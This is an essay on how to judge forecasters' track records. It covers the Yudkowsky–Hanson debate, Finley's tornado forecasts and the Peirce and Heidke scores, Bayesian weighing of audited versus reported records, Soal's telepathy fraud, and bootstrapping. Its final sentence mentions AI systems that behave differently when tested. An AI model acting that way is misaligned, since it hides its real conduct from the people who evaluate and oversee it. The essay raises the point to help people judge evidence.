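Kurzweil at least wrote a list that other people could grade. The blog post *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* accuses Eliezer Yudkowsky of taking credit without such a list. His old debate with Robin Hanson about the development of AI meets only the first of the post's four requirements, which is that the views were on record before the events. The debate lacks clear terms for judging who was right, probabilities, and a large number of forecasts.

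Readers found it hard to settle who had won that debate. In the replies to the post, one reader notes that Hanson expected AI systems to use CYC, a hand-built database of facts, well before they could use ordinary human writing, and that language models have proved him wrong. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks Yudkowsky did better overall, but adds that Yudkowsky imagined a small group suddenly taking over the world with AI, which looked even less likely in 2022, when AI projects were costing billions of dollars. The verdict depends on which parts of the debate one thinks mattered most.

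Daniel Kokotajlo, who also makes forecasts about AI, objects that Yudkowsky never said he had a great track record, but only said things that suggest he thinks his judgement is better than other people's. The post's author accepted this and changed "claimed" to "implied".

Yudkowsky's own reply cites a Metaculus forecast. In April 2022, forecasters there moved their expected date for a weak form of general AI about five years closer, and he asked on Twitter what one would predict that forecast to be three years later. A month later, the date moved closer again by about as much. He now counts his question as a successful prediction of that second move. Eli Tyre, another reader, answers that if the date had not moved again, Yudkowsky could have said that he was only asking, and everyone would have forgotten the tweet.

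Someone else points out that such movements are common, so predicting one within three years is not very impressive. The expected date on a related Metaculus question rose from 2036 in July 2022 to 2043 in September, and later fell to 2038.

Tyre's objection seems decisive to me on scoring, because a remark that could only have counted in its author's favour can't be part of a track record. The objection doesn't show Yudkowsky's judgement is bad.

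He says he avoids naming years and probabilities because he fears that his stated numbers would be worse than his intuitions. They might be, but no one can check unless he states them.

### Fairer grading and what it costs

The most direct remedy is to write the resolution rules before the outcome. Kurzweil and Kapor negotiated elaborate rules for their bet, so Kurzweil can say in advance that a pass in 2033 would lose him the bet. This takes a lot of work, and people often can't agree on a question that captures their disagreement. Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for bets on the future of AI and, after long discussion, settled on one about whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One gave it 8% and the other 16%. Christiano expected the result to be mostly noise, and a single event on which two people differ so little can't show much about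 who is the better forecaster.

Graders who don't know who made a prediction can't favour or punish its author. Armstrong's volunteers knew they were grading Kurzweil, and hiding his identity would have been difficult, because anyone who looked up a statement online could have found the book. One reader suggested also grading a 1998 book of predictions by Joseph McMoneagle, who claims to see the future by psychic means. Mixing statements from both books would make it harder to guess who wrote which, and would provide a score to compare with Kurzweil's. It would also roughly double the work, and graders would lose some of the context they need to understand a statement.

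Using several graders reduces the effect of one person's quirks, though not of a prejudice they all share. The graders also have to work independently. Youtopia volunteers who gave a second opinion added it beside the first, which may have influenced them. This could explain why one reader's first impression of the 2009 data was that the Youtopia volunteers agreed with each other more than Armstrong's nine did. Volunteers also drop out, as half of Armstrong's did, and they make mistakes. For the 2019 grading, a reader warned that someone would probably take 5 to mean "true", and Armstrong planned to look for graders who had the scale backwards.

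Publishing graders' disagreements helps readers interpret an average grade. An average of 3 could mean that nobody could decide, or that half the graders thought the statement plainly true and half plainly false. *Kurzweil's predictions' individual scores* therefore gives the average, the spread and the share of "cannot decide" grades for each statement about 2019. For the 2009 predictions, Armstrong released the grades but not the graders' comments, so outsiders can see that the graders disagreed but often not why. Only about a quarter of the grades had comments, and he thought the volunteers would be uncomfortable seeing their informal notes in public.

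Even a public scorecard with stated rules can be wrong. World Monitor, a service that publishes AI-generated forecasts about politics and economics, keeps a ledger of its forecasts and scores them itself. In *We Grade Our Own Forecasts*, its founder, Habib (2026), reported a Brier score of 0.202 for 32 forecasts as of July 2026. The score excluded another 92, about three quarters of the 124 that had reached a resolution, because their resolution rules proved too vague.

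On 7 October 2026 Habib added a notice that these figures were unreliable. An audit had found that the scoring system recorded some outcomes without reading the data needed to determine them, counted some forecasts more than once, and scored some at a different probability from the one first published. The July article contained a promise that forecasts would keep their original probabilities for ever. It also disclosed weaknesses in the service, including the discarded forecasts and poor results against prediction markets, but these disclosures would not have helped a reader find the errors. Finding them required rescoring the original forecasts against the outcome data.

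## Base rates: when high accuracy shows no skill

When an event is rare, even a complete, unaltered and fairly graded record of high accuracy can be worthless as evidence of knowledge. Northern Vermont University's *The "Climatology" Technique* uses an example in which it rains in Los Angeles on one summer day in a hundred. Anyone who says "no rain" every summer morning would then be right about 99% of the time.

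### Finley's tornado forecasts

In 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. From March to May, usually twice a day, he had declared conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States either favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, combines the results in one table, which treats "favourable" as a forecast that a tornado would occur:

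| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 28 + 2,680 = 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months later the geologist Grove Karl Gilbert pointed out that someone who always said "no tornado" would have done better. That person would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%, without using any weather data. Gilbert still said that Finley's work showed encouraging progress and that he objected only to the scoring, in a passage that Halbert (2021) quotes in *Library Series*.

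Gilbert was right on both counts. Always saying "no tornado" produces 51 errors, all of them missed tornadoes. Finley made 95 errors, because his 100 warnings included 72 false alarms and caught only 28 of the tornadoes, missing 23. A missed tornado and a false alarm lower accuracy equally, so a warning improves a forecaster's expected accuracy only if it is more likely than not to come true. Few forecasters could be that sure of a tornado in one district within a few hours, so someone who cared only about accuracy would hardly ever issue a warning.

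The German meteorologist Köppen suggested looking at what happened after each kind of forecast. Tornadoes followed 28% of Finley's warnings but only 0.9% of his "no tornado" forecasts. The base rate was 1.8%, so a tornado was about 15 times as likely as usual after a warning. A forecaster who always says "no tornado" can't give people that information, however accurate he is.

Köppen applied the same method to two sets of temperature forecasts for Hamburg in the summer of 1883. The weather turned out cold after 50% of the month-ahead "warm" forecasts and 54% of the "cold" ones, so these forecasts were almost useless, even though more than half of the "cold" ones came true. For the daily forecasts, the corresponding figures were 8% and 95%.

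Whether people should have acted on Finley's warnings is a separate matter. Heeding all of them would have meant 72 false alarms and notice of 28 tornadoes. That is worthwhile if notice of a tornado prevents more than about 2.6 times the harm a false alarm causes. Nichols, another contributor to the debate, argued in 1890 that a probability too low to justify an ordinary weather forecast might still justify a tornado warning.

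Finley's forecasts may also have been better than his results suggest. He had more than 800 reporting stations, but he said they were too few to cover the districts and the reports were incomplete. Some of the 72 "false alarms" may have been tornadoes that nobody reported.

### Two scores that allow for the base rate

The *hit rate* is the share of events that the forecaster predicted, which for Finley is 28/51, or 55%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of non-events for which the forecaster gave a warning, here 72/2,752, or 2.6%. It is easy to confuse with the share of Finley's warnings that were false, which was 72%.

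The philosopher and logician Charles Peirce proposed subtracting one rate from the other:

Peirce score = hit rate − false alarm rate = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523

Peirce derived this score by imagining a forecaster who consults an infallible source on a fraction *i* of occasions and guesses on the rest, issuing a warning with probability *r*. His hit rate would be *i* + (1 − *i*)*r* and his false alarm rate (1 − *i*)*r*, so the difference between them is *i*. Finley's results are what we would expect from someone who had perfect information 52% of the time and guessed the other 48%. Someone who always says "no tornado" scores 0 because his hit rate and false alarm rate are both zero, and someone who always says "tornado" also scores 0 because both rates are 100%.

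The Heidke score starts from accuracy and removes the part that guessing would have achieved. Suppose someone issued 100 warnings at random over the same 2,803 occasions. On average he would catch 100 × 51/2,803 = 1.8 tornadoes and would correctly say "no tornado" about 2,653.8 times, giving him an accuracy of 94.7%. The score is the share of the remaining distance to 100% that the forecaster covered:

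Heidke score = (96.6 − 94.7) / (100 − 94.7) ≈ 0.36

(The unrounded figures give 0.355.) CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* describes this as a 36% improvement over chance. The same method works with more than two possible outcomes. With three equally common outcomes, guessing is right 33% of the time, so an accuracy of only 45% gives a Heidke score of 0.175.

To see what each score encourages, we can change Finley's forecasts and score them again. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, supposes that Finley had tossed a coin after each warning and withdrawn about half of them. The third row of this table instead gives him another 72 false alarms and no more hits:

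| Forecasts | Accuracy | Peirce | Heidke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley's own | 96.6% | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| About half the warnings withdrawn at random | 97.4% | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Twice as many false alarms | 94.0% | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Always "no tornado" | 98.2% | 0 | 0 |

Withdrawing warnings at random throws away information and lowers both the Peirce and Heidke scores, yet it raises accuracy. The two scores differ much more over the extra false alarms, which hardly affect the Peirce score but reduce the Heidke score by about a third. In the Peirce score, each hit adds 1/51 and each false alarm subtracts only 1/2,752, so a forecaster gains by issuing a warning whenever the chance of a tornado is above the base rate of 1.8%. Starting from Finley's results, an added warning needs a chance of being right above about 19% to raise the Heidke score and above 50% to raise accuracy.

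No one score suits every purpose. The Peirce score suits a town where a missed tornado is a disaster and a false alarm means spending an hour in the cellar. The Heidke score is better if people stop listening after too many false alarms. The mathematician Doolittle published the Heidke formula in 1888, almost forty years before Heidke, but did not claim that it had any scientific value. He thought it was a mistake to average forecasts of tornadoes with forecasts of no tornadoes, and that subtracting chance only made the result's "worthlessness less apparent". Publishing the four numbers in the table lets readers calculate whichever score they need.

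Finley's skill is unlikely to have been luck, since chance would have given him about two hits and he had 28. Stephenson calculates a standard error of 0.069 for the Peirce score, which puts Finley's 0.52 more than seven standard errors above zero. This probably overstates the certainty, because neighbouring districts share the same weather and so the 2,803 forecasts are not independent.

### Skill scores for probabilities

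A forecaster who states probabilities has a Brier score, and the *Brier skill score* compares it with the Brier score of a reference forecast:

Brier skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / reference Brier score)

A perfect forecaster gets a skill score of 1, one who only matches the reference gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative number. Brier's ten example forecasts scored 0.095, and always stating the base rate of 30% would have scored 0.21, so their skill score is 1 − 0.095/0.21 = 0.55. The skill score is the same on Brier's original scale.

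The 30% in this example is the share of those ten occasions on which it rained, which nobody could have known beforehand. A reference calculated from the outcomes themselves is a little unfair to the forecaster. If he correctly predicts an unusually wet month, the reference already includes the extra rain, so he gets no credit for predicting it. The meteorologist Clayton complained of this in 1889 and preferred to use frequencies from earlier years.

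A more serious problem arises when the checker combines cases with different base rates. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine a planet with two small islands where nobody can forecast the weather beyond saying how often each kind occurs on each island. Suppose the temperature goes above zero on 90% of days on the warm island and 10% on the cold one, and a forecaster states those probabilities every day. His Brier score is 0.09. Over both islands together the base rate is 50%, and always stating 50% would score 0.25, so his skill score is 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64. This makes him look like an excellent forecaster, although he knows only how often the temperature goes above zero on each island.

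Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days on each island and found that three widely used skill scores all rose as the islands' climates moved further apart. Comparing the forecaster with each island's own base rate fixes this and brings his skill score down to zero. The same problem can arise with any list of questions with different base rates. Someone who predicts elections in both safe and marginal seats can get a high score just by knowing which seats are safe.

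In *Verification of Tornado Predictions* (1887), the meteorologist H. Allen Hazen made a similar objection to the scoring of Finley's forecasts. He thought it wrong to group districts that had one tornado a year with districts that had thirty or more. Some of Finley's apparent skill may have come from knowing where tornadoes are common, but probably not all of it. There were about 156 forecasts per district, so a district where tornadoes occurred on 28% of occasions would have had about 44 of the 51 tornadoes in the table.

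### Choosing the reference forecast

A skill score always answers the question "better than what?", and the answer can change the verdict completely. Here is an invented forecaster with a Brier score of 0.15 on a set of yes-or-no questions, 30% of which turned out "yes":

| Reference forecast | Its Brier score | Forecaster's skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Base rate of 30% | 0.21 | 0.29 |
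| "Same as last time", right four times in five | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Median of other forecasters | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Market price | 0.14 | −0.07 |

He could truthfully advertise a skill of 40%, while someone else could truthfully say that he did worse than the market.

Weather forecasters usually choose the long-run average or persistence, the assumption that current conditions will continue, as the reference. The US Climate Prediction Center's *Skill Score Explanation* says the standard is often a thirty-year average. Combining simple methods can make a stricter reference. Lloyd Hughes (2004) describes a "no skill" control for forecasts of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. The control combines the long-run average, the latest values and their recent trend. A complicated climate model that can't beat it adds nothing to what simple statistics could provide.

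In conference slides, Maillier examines the Met Office's winter forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pattern of air pressure that affects how mild or cold European winters are. Over 59 winters, the forecasts had the right sign 68% of the time, which is better than a coin toss. But averaging the values for the two preceding winters gave the right sign 69% of the time, with a mean squared error of 0.89 against the Met Office's 1.07. Maillier concludes that the Met Office's forecast was of no real benefit to someone making decisions. However, if the averaging rule was chosen as the best of many tried on the same 59 winters, its success may be partly luck, like that of an incubated fund.

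Questions about politics or business may have no useful long-run average, and a better reference is what other people think. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can serve as a probability. Another reference is the median probability given by a crowd of forecasters. Crowds can be hard to beat because individual errors partly cancel out. The Brier score of a crowd's *mean* forecast is never worse than the average of its members' scores. The median lacks this guarantee, but a few absurd answers hardly move it.

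The right reference depends on what you would use if you didn't have the forecaster. A forecaster who copies the market price each morning has no skill compared with the market and is useless to anyone who can look up the price, but he may be very useful to someone who can't. The reference must also date from the same moment as the forecast. If a forecaster gave his probability on Monday, comparing it with Friday's price credits him with the weekend's news.

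Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, describes two further problems with skill scores. A skill score measures progress towards perfection, which is often unattainable, so a score of 0.1 may come from a poor forecaster or from one who did nearly as well as possible. Skill scores are also biased in small samples. In one example, two equally good forecasters predict quantities such as temperatures, and one serves as the reference for the other. With *N* forecasts, the expected skill score is 1 − *N*/(*N* − 2) instead of zero, which is −0.25 for ten forecasts and about −0.02 for a hundred. Wheatcroft prefers the plain difference between the two forecasters' scores because it doesn't have this bias.

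### Easy and hard questions

Forecasters who can choose their questions can improve their scores without becoming more skilled. Clayton noticed in 1891 that the percentage of correct weather forecasts goes up when the weather is settled, so someone who chooses when to forecast can wait for settled days.

Suppose Ann picks events that have a 95% chance of happening and always says 85%, ten percentage points too low. Ben picks events that have a 60% chance and always says 60%. By the formula given earlier, Ann's expected Brier score is (0.10)² + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0575, and Ben's is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. Ben is the better forecaster, but his expected score is about four times as bad.

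Unlike in this example, a real checker doesn't know the true probabilities, so he can't easily tell how hard the questions were. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* tries to solve this by using the forecaster's own probabilities. If she says 85% and believes it, she expects a Brier score of 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275 on that question. If her actual average is much worse than the average her probabilities imply, she was overconfident. But this comparison is easy to cheat, as the essay acknowledges. Someone who says 50% to every question expects 0.25 and gets exactly 0.25, so she matches her expected score without knowing anything about the questions.

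It is much better to have everyone answer the same questions. If Ann and Ben both answer a list made up equally of the 95% and the 60% events, and Ann is still ten points off each time, her expected score is 0.154 and his is 0.144. The difficulty of the questions affects both scores equally, so the 0.01 difference comes entirely from Ann's ten-point error. It would take about 230 questions for this difference to reach twice its standard error, so even a fair comparison needs a long list.

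The forecasters also need to answer at the same time, since an election is easier to predict the night before than a year ahead. If Ann and Ben are compared only on the questions they both answered, Ann can gain by skipping those where she expects Ben to do better. Filling in her missing answers, as with the missing rain forecasts, is safer.

Even on a common list of questions, beating the other participants means little if none of them knows the subject, so it helps to include a market price or a simple statistical rule as an extra competitor. If all the questions are easy, everyone scores well and the differences are too small to show who is better. Likewise, in Hamill and Juras's island example, even useless forecasts scored as nearly perfect when the two climates were very different, which left little room for a good forecaster to stand out.

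These base rates are all frequencies of events, such as the 1.8% of occasions on which Finley's districts had a tornado. To judge how likely it is that a forecaster with a good score is skilled, one needs a different base rate, the share of would-be tornado forecasters who have any skill.

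## What a record proves, and what a mere report of it proves

When each prediction is as hard as calling a coin toss, how much a forecaster's audited record proves depends on its length and on how rare skilled forecasters are. A record that is only reported proves far less, and making it longer hardly helps.

### How many predictions are enough

A predictor with a perfect record may still be wrong some of the time. If it is wrong with probability p each time, the chance of n correct predictions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out only the error rates that would give such a run less than a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit for p of about 3/n, which they call the rule of three.

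After 100 predictions without a mistake, the true error rate could therefore still be as high as 3%. After ten, it could be as high as 26% (the rule gives 30% because it is less accurate for short records). A firm that claims 99.9% accuracy would need about 3,000 correct predictions in a row to support that claim.

Modest skill is hard to tell from luck. A forecaster who is right 60% of the time on even-odds questions will average 12 out of 20, but someone tossing a coin gets 12 or more about a quarter of the time. With 150 questions, the checker can set a pass mark of 86, which a coin-tosser reaches about 4% of the time and the 60% forecaster about 77% of the time. Researchers aim for roughly these rates when they plan an experiment. Telling 55% from 50% this reliably takes about 620 questions, because halving the advantage over chance roughly quadruples the number needed.

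These figures assume that getting one question right has no bearing on the others. A forecaster who correctly calls 50 seats in one election may have made only one good guess, about the national swing. If predictions come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between being right on one question and being right on another in the same group, then n predictions are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

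independent ones. With 150 predictions in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, that is 150/3.7, or about 41. The forecaster would need 555 such predictions to provide as much evidence as 150 independent ones.

### How likely it is that the forecaster is skilled

Someone who predicts by tossing a coin gets 90 or more out of 150 right less than 1% of the time. That doesn't mean someone who gets 90 right has a 99% chance of being skilled.

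A puzzle from the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky shows why. In a certain city, 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness says that the cab in an accident was blue, and a test shows that he identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. Most people put the probability that the cab was blue at about 80%. Sherry (2005), in *Bayes's Theorem and Reliability*, defends the usual textbook answer of 41%. If 100 such accidents involved 15 blue cabs and 85 green ones, the witness would call 12 of the blue cabs blue, but also 17 of the green ones, so he would be right in only 12 of the 29 cases where he said "blue".

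Levin thinks "80% reliable" normally means that 80% of the witness's statements are true, which would leave nothing to calculate. Sherry replies that the court showed the witness cabs whose colours it knew and counted how many he identified correctly, whereas the jury doesn't know the cab's colour and has to infer it from what he said.

Sherry also shows that the choice of test cases can change a witness's score. A witness who recognises 85% of green cabs but only half of blue ones scores about 80% when tested on the city's mix of cabs, and 67.5% on equal numbers of each. The jury can't tell from either figure how well he recognises blue cabs, so even an audited record needs separate scores for different kinds of case.

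To work out how likely it is that a forecaster is skilled, we can use Bayes' rule, which is simplest when written with odds:

odds of skill after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the predictor is skilled than if he isn't. Suppose that one predictor in 10,000 can call coin tosses without error and the rest are guessing. An auditor watches one of them call 20 tosses correctly. A skilled predictor was certain to do this, while a guesser had one chance in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, so the likelihood ratio is 1,048,576. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9,999 by this ratio gives about 105 to 1, or about a 99% chance that he is skilled.

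The result depends on what we mean by "skilled". If it means right 90% of the time, the same 20 calls give a likelihood ratio of about 127,000, and the chance that the predictor is skilled is 93%. If it means right 60% of the time, the ratio is only 38, because a predictor with that accuracy would rarely get 20 in a row right either.

A forecaster who is right 60% of the time is about 20 times as likely as a guesser to get exactly 90 of 150 answers right. If one forecaster in ten is that skilled, this record raises the chance that this forecaster is one of them to 69%. If only one in 10,000 is, the chance is still only 0.2%, so the record is almost certainly luck. People who disagree about how common skill is can therefore reasonably disagree about such a record, but 20 correct coin calls in a row would convince nearly all of them that the caller was doing more than guessing.

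### When you have only the report

Now remove the auditor. A man tells you that he called 20 coin tosses correctly, and you have only his word for it. All you have observed is that he made this claim, so you need to know how often skilled and unskilled predictors would make it:

likelihood ratio = P(claim | skilled) / P(claim | unskilled)

The top of this fraction is at most 1. If a share f of unskilled predictors would make the same claim, the bottom is f, so the ratio is at most 1/f.

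Suppose that 1% of unskilled predictors would claim a perfect run whatever happened, and that everyone else tells the truth. The ratio is then at most 100. If one person in 10,000 has the gift, hearing the claim raises the chance to about 1%. The table compares this with an audited record of the same length:

| Correct calls in a row | Chance of the gift, audited | Chance of the gift, only reported |
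|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 9.3% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 99.1% | 1.0% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 1.0% |

Auditing a record of five correct calls makes little difference, because luck is a bigger worry than lying. By 20 calls, luck is a very unlikely explanation, and the only real worry is that the predictor is lying. An unaudited claim of 100 correct calls is no better evidence than a claim of 20, because a liar can make either one just as easily.

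A more impressive claim can be weaker evidence of skill. If only one in five skilled predictors could truthfully claim 100 correct calls in a row, while 1% of unskilled predictors would still claim it, the likelihood ratio falls from 100 to 20.

It is simpler to let f cover every claim at least as good as the stranger's "95 out of 100" than to count only claims of exactly that figure. Counting only exact matches would make f tiny, since hardly any liars would pick that number, but it would also shrink the top of the fraction, since few skilled predictors would score exactly 95.

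You can often tell what would make f smaller for a particular stranger, even though you can't look up its value. For example, he might name a notary who holds the full list and invite you to phone her. Fewer liars would do this, because one call could expose them. If only one unskilled predictor in 10,000 would take that risk, the ratio could be as high as 10,000, which would raise the chance that he has the gift to about 50% before you called. The invitation lowers f only if he thinks you might call, since otherwise a liar risks nothing by making it.

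A second witness helps if he saw the tosses himself and is as unlikely to lie as the first. Two independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 100, have a combined ratio of 10,000. A friend who repeats what the predictor told him adds no further evidence.

### Mrs Stewart's card guesses

In *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, part of his textbook *Probability Theory*, the physicist E. T. Jaynes applied this reasoning to a real report. In 1954 Samuel Soal and Frederick Bateman published the results of experiments in which Gloria Stewart tried to guess cards by telepathy. Random guessing would be right one time in five, which over 37,100 trials gives about 7,420 correct guesses, with a standard deviation of 77. Soal and Bateman reported that she got 9,410 right.

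The success rate was only 25.4%, where guessing would give 20%, but over so many trials that is 25.8 standard deviations above chance. The data are about 10¹³⁶ times more likely if they came from a telepath with that success rate than if they came from a guesser. Jaynes put his prior odds for extrasensory perception at one in ten billion. If telepathy and chance had been the only possible explanations, the data would have outweighed even those odds.

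Jaynes thought readers had good reason to consider explanations other than telepathy for Mrs Stewart's reported score. Someone might have made mistakes in the records or left out her bad days. She might have been playing a trick with a small mirror, or the experimenters might have made the whole thing up. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Each could explain the score about as well as telepathy, and he judged each more likely than telepathy to begin with.

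Jaynes gives no figure for deception, but suppose it had a prior probability of one in 1,000. The data practically eliminate chance, leaving telepathy and deception with probabilities in proportion to their priors. The probability of telepathy rises from one in ten billion to one in ten million, while that of deception rises from one in 1,000 to near certainty. Telepathy is now 1,000 times more probable, which is the largest increase the 1/f limit allows when f is one in 1,000. A more astonishing score wouldn't have raised it further. This is why Jaynes says that sensational reports of telepathy defeat their own purpose.

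Neither deception nor telepathy predicts a score of 25.4% in particular. A cheat could have chosen any score, and Jaynes favoured telepathy by setting the imagined telepath's success rate to match the data. His conclusion depends much more on the priors than on how well each explanation predicts the score. Someone who thought telepathy was as common as faulty or fraudulent experiments would be undecided between them.

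Jaynes points out that the same reasoning can lead sensible people to reject the truth. When the mathematician Laplace was young, educated people dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky. They changed their minds after a fall at Laigle in 1803 left fragments that French scientists could study. Jaynes and G. L. Bretthorst also met disbelief at first when they developed a method of estimating the frequencies in a signal that was orders of magnitude more precise than the usual one. Jaynes thinks people would have believed a claim of a 50% improvement at once. The two men won over the doubters by giving away the computer programs so that they could try the method on their own data, which a fraud would hardly have done.

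### What turned up in Soal's records

By the time Jaynes wrote, other researchers had found evidence of fraud in Soal's work. Psi Encyclopedia's *Samuel George Soal* recounts the discovery. The Society for Psychical Research, which owns the encyclopedia, once elected Soal its president, so it had no obvious reason to discredit him.

Before the Stewart tests, Soal had reported similar success with a man called Basil Shackleton. The precautions in those tests did much more to stop Shackleton cheating than to stop Soal. Shackleton sat in a different room from the person looking at the cards, witnesses attended, and the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad received handwritten copies of the score sheets by post. But an extract from the original report, in *Soal's Target Digits* (Garton, 2010), shows that Soal usually drew up the list of target cards himself, alone in his lodgings.

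When an American psychologist asked to see a score sheet in 1956, Soal said he had lost the records on a train, but Broad still had his copies. The statistician Betty Markwick analysed them by computer and reported in 1978 that Soal had reused some sequences of target digits, occasionally inserting an extra digit. Shackleton's guesses nearly always matched these extra digits. Garton cautions that this evidence directly implicated only 13 of the 529 runs, and that Markwick later called fraud "virtually conclusive" only for runs in two of the 40 sittings.

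Some of Soal's sheets from the Stewart tests had survived in the Society's archives. In 2000 Donald West, a researcher at the Society, asked Markwick to help him examine them, and they published their findings in 2018. According to Psi Encyclopedia, nearly all the sheets supposedly in Mrs Stewart's handwriting were later copies, as were most of the score sheets. Soal had sometimes begun to write a date in the 1950s on a sheet from the 1940s and then corrected it. Bateman said that his signature on one of the copies was a forgery.

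Forged copies don't by themselves show how Soal raised the scores. Markwick thinks he swapped in false lists of guesses during the sessions and altered target digits that he had left faint or easy to change. On the surviving original score sheets, some digits that produced hits differ from their neighbours in ink or alignment, and West could pick these out independently. No one can now say whether any of Mrs Stewart's scores were genuine.

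Jaynes's calculation couldn't have revealed any of this, because it would have given the same result for an honest experimenter who reported the same score. To find out whether Soal was honest, people had to examine the score sheets.

### Can a source vouch for itself?

Some people who would never accept a stranger's word about his own record will accept an instrument's or a method's own results as proof that it is reliable. Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* discusses a well-known example by the philosopher Jonathan Vogel. Roxanne has never checked whether her car's fuel gauge works. Each day she reads the gauge, concludes that the tank is as full as it shows, and notes that the gauge was right. Eventually she has a long list of readings she has marked correct, and she decides that the gauge is reliable.

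Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*. The reasoning is clearly flawed, but the flaw is hard to identify. Vogel used the example to argue against reliabilism, which in the form Titelbaum considers holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's gauge works, so reliabilism implies that she is justified each day in believing the tank is as full as the gauge shows. The rest follows by ordinary reasoning.

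Titelbaum calls Roxanne's procedure a "no-lose investigation". She knew in advance that she would find a match every time, so her readings could never have counted against the gauge. He argues that an inquiry that can't undermine a conclusion can't support it either. A gauge compared with itself matches 100% of the time whether it works or not, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the matches shouldn't change her opinion of the gauge.

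In his second example, a king wants to know whether a visiting jester, Giacomo, is really a ladies' man, and orders him to tell stories of his conquests. If Giacomo has had any, the stories must be true, and if he hasn't, he must invent convincing ones. The king will hear the same sort of stories either way, so he learns nothing about Giacomo from them, even if they happen to be true.

A real gauge's readings could show Roxanne that it was broken, for example by going from full to empty in a minute while the car was parked. Titelbaum rules this out by supposing that her brother drives the car or adds fuel every day, so that no pattern of readings would look odd. Without this supposition, sensible-looking readings would be weak evidence that the gauge works, since a gauge that always reads a quarter too high would also give sensible-looking readings.

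Stewart Cohen argues that the trouble affects not only reliabilism but any theory that lets a source justify your beliefs before you have reason to think the source reliable. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (McBride, 2017) retells his example of a red table. Cohen's son worries that a table in a shop is white with red lights shining on it. Cohen answers that the table looks red, so it is red, so it isn't a white table under red lights. The boy has reason to be dissatisfied, because a white table under red lights would also look red. Cohen calls this the problem of easy knowledge.

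Refusing to trust any source until you have checked it would prevent bootstrapping, but you would need a second source for the check, and a third to check the second. Titelbaum reports James Van Cleve's argument that any theory strict enough to prevent bootstrapping leads to the sceptical conclusion that we can't know anything. *Easy knowledge*, a reply to Cohen, tries to avoid the choice between bootstrapping and scepticism. It keeps the idea that we can know some things without first checking the source, and questions whether the bootstrapping case, as Cohen presents it, is possible.

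The difficulty is greatest for the senses. To show from their track record that your eyes are reliable, you have to check whether they were right in the past, which you can only do by looking again or using another sense. The philosopher William Alston called this *epistemic circularity*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, you can't regard yourself as justified in accepting the argument's premises unless you already assume that your senses are reliable, though the argument isn't logically circular, because its conclusion isn't one of its premises. Alston thought that such an argument could still justify its conclusion. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* argues that accepting this has more serious drawbacks than he realised.

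Whoever is right about the senses, a fuel gauge or a forecaster is easier to check, because we have other ways to find out what happened. Roxanne can put a dipstick in the tank. Reading it depends on her eyesight too, but it could show a different level from the gauge. Similarly, a firm that forecasts its sales with a computer model can check the forecasts by counting the sales. If it has no sales figures for some regions and fills them in with the model's own estimates, the forecasts for those regions will look excellent even if they are wrong. The firm should leave those regions out of the score until it has counted their sales.

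People can make the same mistake when they compare themselves with others. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, imagines that you and a friend, whom you consider equally good at judging horse races, disagree about which horse won. If you think you are 70% likely to be right just because the opinion is yours, the disagreement gives you some evidence that you are the better judge. After enough disagreements, you could conclude that you are much better without ever checking which horses won. Elga finds this absurd, and concludes that you should give your friend's judgement as much weight as your own. Other philosophers reject that conclusion, partly because it seems to require us to give up most of our opinions on controversial subjects. Even if they are right, a list of disagreements in which you assumed you were mostly right is not a track record.

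### Credibility built up to be spent

Even an audited record may not expose Lipton's confidence trickster, who is honest until a large bet comes along. Suppose you think an adviser is equally likely to be honest or to be an opportunist who will cheat you when it pays. He gives you 20 tips on £10 bets, and you confirm that all 20 were truthful. If an opportunist would have a one in ten chance of lying each time, this record raises the probability that the adviser is honest from 50% to 89%. But if £10 is too little for an opportunist to bother lying about, he would also have told the truth all 20 times. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the probability that the adviser is honest stays at 50%.

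The opportunist has a good reason to be truthful over small sums. If he earns £10 from each honest tip and expects to sell you 50 more, your trust is worth about £500 to him, so he will tell the truth until he sees a chance to make more than that from a single lie. Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models this kind of situation. Someone repeatedly takes advice from an informant who may be a friend or an enemy, and finds out afterwards whether each piece of advice was true. An enemy may give accurate information for a while to gain trust, then deceive when enough is at stake, even though nobody will believe him afterwards.

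You should look at what an adviser stood to gain by lying in the cases you checked, because honesty when he had a lot to gain is much better evidence than a hundred honest answers about trivial matters. You can also split a large bet into several smaller ones, so that he never gains more from a single lie than from keeping your business. Neither method helps if he can tell which cases you will check. The same problem arises with AI systems that behave differently when tested.

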